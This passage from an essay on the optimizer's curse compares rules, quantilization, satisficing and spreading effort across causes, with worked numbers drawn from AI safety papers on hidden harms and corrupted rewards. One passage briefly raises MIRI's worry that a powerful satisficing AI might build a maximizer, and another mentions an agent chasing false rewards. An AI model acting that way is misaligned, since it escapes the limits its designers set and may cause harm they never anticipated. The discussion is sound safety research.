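### Does shrinking the estimates make the rule unnecessary?

An act consequentialist can reply that the bar of 4 came from calculating the expected values of acts. The woman who applies it compares eleven acts, one of which is following the rule, and takes the one with the highest expected value. The rule has no special authority in this comparison, and following it is just the act whose value she knows best. If the prior is correct, this reply is right, and no way of using the estimates does better on average. The time and effort of calculation and the loss of trust that Hooker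 describes would still count against it.

But she may not have a correct prior. Someone who has nearly always followed a rule has seen few departures from it, and so knows little about what they are usually worth. Suppose she believes that the variance of true gains is 4, when it is really 1. Her bar drops from 4 to 1, she departs 87 per cent of the time, and she loses about 0.22 per decision. If she instead never departs, she misses a gain of only 0.02. A strict rule is therefore a good substitute for an uncertain prior when the estimates are poor, but it misses large gains when they are precise.

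The curse applies to rules too, because people also choose them by their estimated value. The advantage of a well-tested rule comes from the testing. Suppose the true values of ten possible rules have a variance of 1. If people have tried each rule in a hundred cases, and each case has an independent error with a variance of 4, the noise variance of each average is only 0.04, and the rule that looks best is overestimated by about 0.06. If nobody has tried the rules, and each estimate is as noisy as the estimate of a single act, the overestimate is 2.75.

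That advantage shrinks as a rule gains exceptions. "Never lie to an employer" has a long record, but "never lie to an employer, except about leaving early on a Friday" has hardly any. Someone who compares thousands of such rules is close to comparing acts again. Hooker has another reason to keep rules few and simple, since complicated ones are harder to teach and remember.

### Choosing at random from the top few per cent

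Some procedures limit the damage from bad estimates without a prior over true values. One is *quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and presented in a 2016 paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between imitating a person and maximizing expected value. A quantilizer needs a *base distribution* γ, which might give the probability that a person would perform each act, and a fraction q. It then works as follows:

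1. It sorts the acts by estimated value.
2. It keeps the highest-ranked acts that together make up a fraction q of the probability in γ.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to its probability in γ.

Suppose each act *a* has a hidden cost c(a), some harm that its estimate leaves out, and that this cost is never negative. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks *a*. The acts it keeps become 1/q times as likely as they were in γ and the others become impossible, so Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. It follows that

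expected cost = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent imitated the base distribution. For example, suppose people perform an act once in a million times, and it does a million units of harm. Imitating them does one unit of harm on average. If the act has the highest estimate, a maximizer performs it every time and does a million units of harm each time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most 10 units of expected harm, and one with q = 0.01 does at most 100. These limits hold even if nobody knows which act is harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

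Best-of-n selection, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was for the language model. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit but gets higher scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 1 per cent averages 2.67. Ryan Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019) reports Taylor's proof that no procedure with the same limit can have a higher average estimate than a quantilizer. The limit gives very little protection when n is large. At 60,000 answers, the largest number in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the hidden harm could be up to 60,000 times that of a typical answer.

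Carey also explains that maximizing the estimate minus a penalty for unusual acts isn't enough, because an agent that does this usually settles on a single act and repeats it. If that act causes a large hidden harm, it does so every time.

A quantilizer gives up value by choosing at random from the top fraction q of acts. If all the estimates are equally noisy, and the true values and errors are normally distributed, the expected true gain is proportional to how far the chosen estimate lies above the mean. With 1,000 acts, the highest estimate averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, while the top 10 per cent averages 1.75. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore gets about 54 per cent of a maximizer's true gain, and one with q = 0.01 gets about 82 per cent. With a million acts, these shares fall to 36 and 55 per cent. The quantilizer overestimates less, but that doesn't make up for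 the lost value if the agent wants the best consequences. Giving up this value makes sense only if some acts have large harms that the estimates miss.

The choice of q depends on how large the hidden harms might be. Suppose the estimates follow a standard normal distribution and are accurate except that they omit these harms, and that imitating the base distribution has an expected hidden harm of 0.1.

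| q | Average estimated value | Highest possible expected cost | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10 | −7.33 |

A q of about 0.2 has the best guarantee here, but this depends on knowing the figure of 0.1. *Embedded Agency* asks how anyone would estimate that error or decide how much risk to accept. This is much like the problem of finding a prior, though designers might roughly estimate the figure by watching how often people's ordinary acts go badly wrong.

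*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a case in which the designers know what share of observed rewards is false. Its agent explores an environment where each state has a reward between 0 and 1, then moves to a random state among those whose observed reward is above a threshold. If 1 per cent of states have false rewards, the paper recommends a threshold of 1 − √0.01, or 0.9. If a tenth of all states have observed rewards above this threshold, at most one in ten of those can have false rewards, so the agent's average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. An agent that maximized observed reward might choose a state with a false reward and get nothing.

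The bound on hidden costs assumes they are never negative, so an act can be worse than its estimate but not better. Carey considers the case without this assumption, where people's ordinary acts might include rare enormous benefits that make up for rare enormous harms. A quantilizer could then keep the harms while dropping the benefits, and only pure imitation would have any guarantee. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly over a series of decisions. If an agent makes ten decisions with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of acts can become up to ten billion times as likely as in the base distribution. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

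### Settling for enough, and spreading the bets

*Satisficing* means looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. Some philosophers have proposed it as a criterion of rightness, so that an act is right if it does enough good. Hooker finds the arguments against that view compelling, but they don't rule out satisficing as a decision procedure.

Satisficing doesn't remove the curse, since an estimate can clear a threshold through luck just as it can come first through luck. Among the thirty speculative charities, a donor who gives to the first one with an estimate above 200 lives per million dollars will, on average, choose one estimated to save about 322 that actually saves about 64. Choosing the charity with the highest estimate saves 91. But the satisficing donor needs to study only five or six charities on average, instead of all thirty. That may be worthwhile if the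 studies are expensive, for the same reason that Hooker's commuter should just buy a bicycle.

A threshold can also weaken the incentive to cheat. A commenter on Carey's post considered teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. If the bonus stops rising above a certain score, a good teacher who is confident of reaching it has less reason to teach to the test, though a weak teacher may still do so. But MIRI mentions the worry that a powerful satisficing AI might build a maximizer, because that could be a very effective way to achieve a good enough result. A quantilizer would be unlikely to do this if the people whose behavior forms its base distribution almost never hand over their decisions to a maximizer.

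Gavin Leech and Jan Kulveit argue in *We can do better than argmax* (2022) that people who want to do the most good should spread their efforts over several causes. (*Argmax* is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value.) They recommend something like soft best-of-n, with the most promising cause getting the most effort. They compare it to visiting the best restaurant about 70 per cent of the time, the second best 20 per cent and the third best 5 per cent. As a community learns more about the causes, it should concentrate more of its effort on the leading one.

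One of their reasons is the optimizer's curse. The cause at the top of the list may be there by luck, and spreading the effort gives the best cause at least something. But among titotal's imaginary charities, spreading the money saved fewer lives unless the donor had overlooked a much noisier estimate. If the donor to the thirty speculative charities gives 70, 20, 5 and 5 per cent to the top four, she saves about 84 lives per million dollars, compared with 91 if she gives everything to the first.

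Leech and Kulveit's other reasons are better. A cause can run out of good uses for more people or money. The second-ranked speculative charity has an expected true value of about 72 lives, so the donor should split her million dollars if the top charity would do over 21 per cent less good with the second half-million than with the first. Trying a lower-ranked cause can also produce information that improves later choices. And a community that always moves to whichever cause is slightly ahead may waste years on retraining.

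Leech and Kulveit accept that an "enlightened" argmax, which allowed for crowding, exploration and each person's abilities, could get the same benefits, and that argmax could also be applied to decision procedures instead of acts. But they doubt that people can do these calculations well for themselves. In their experience, many people take the ranking of a single careers adviser, 80,000 Hours, and adjust it a little for what they are good at, so they all copy the ranking's errors.
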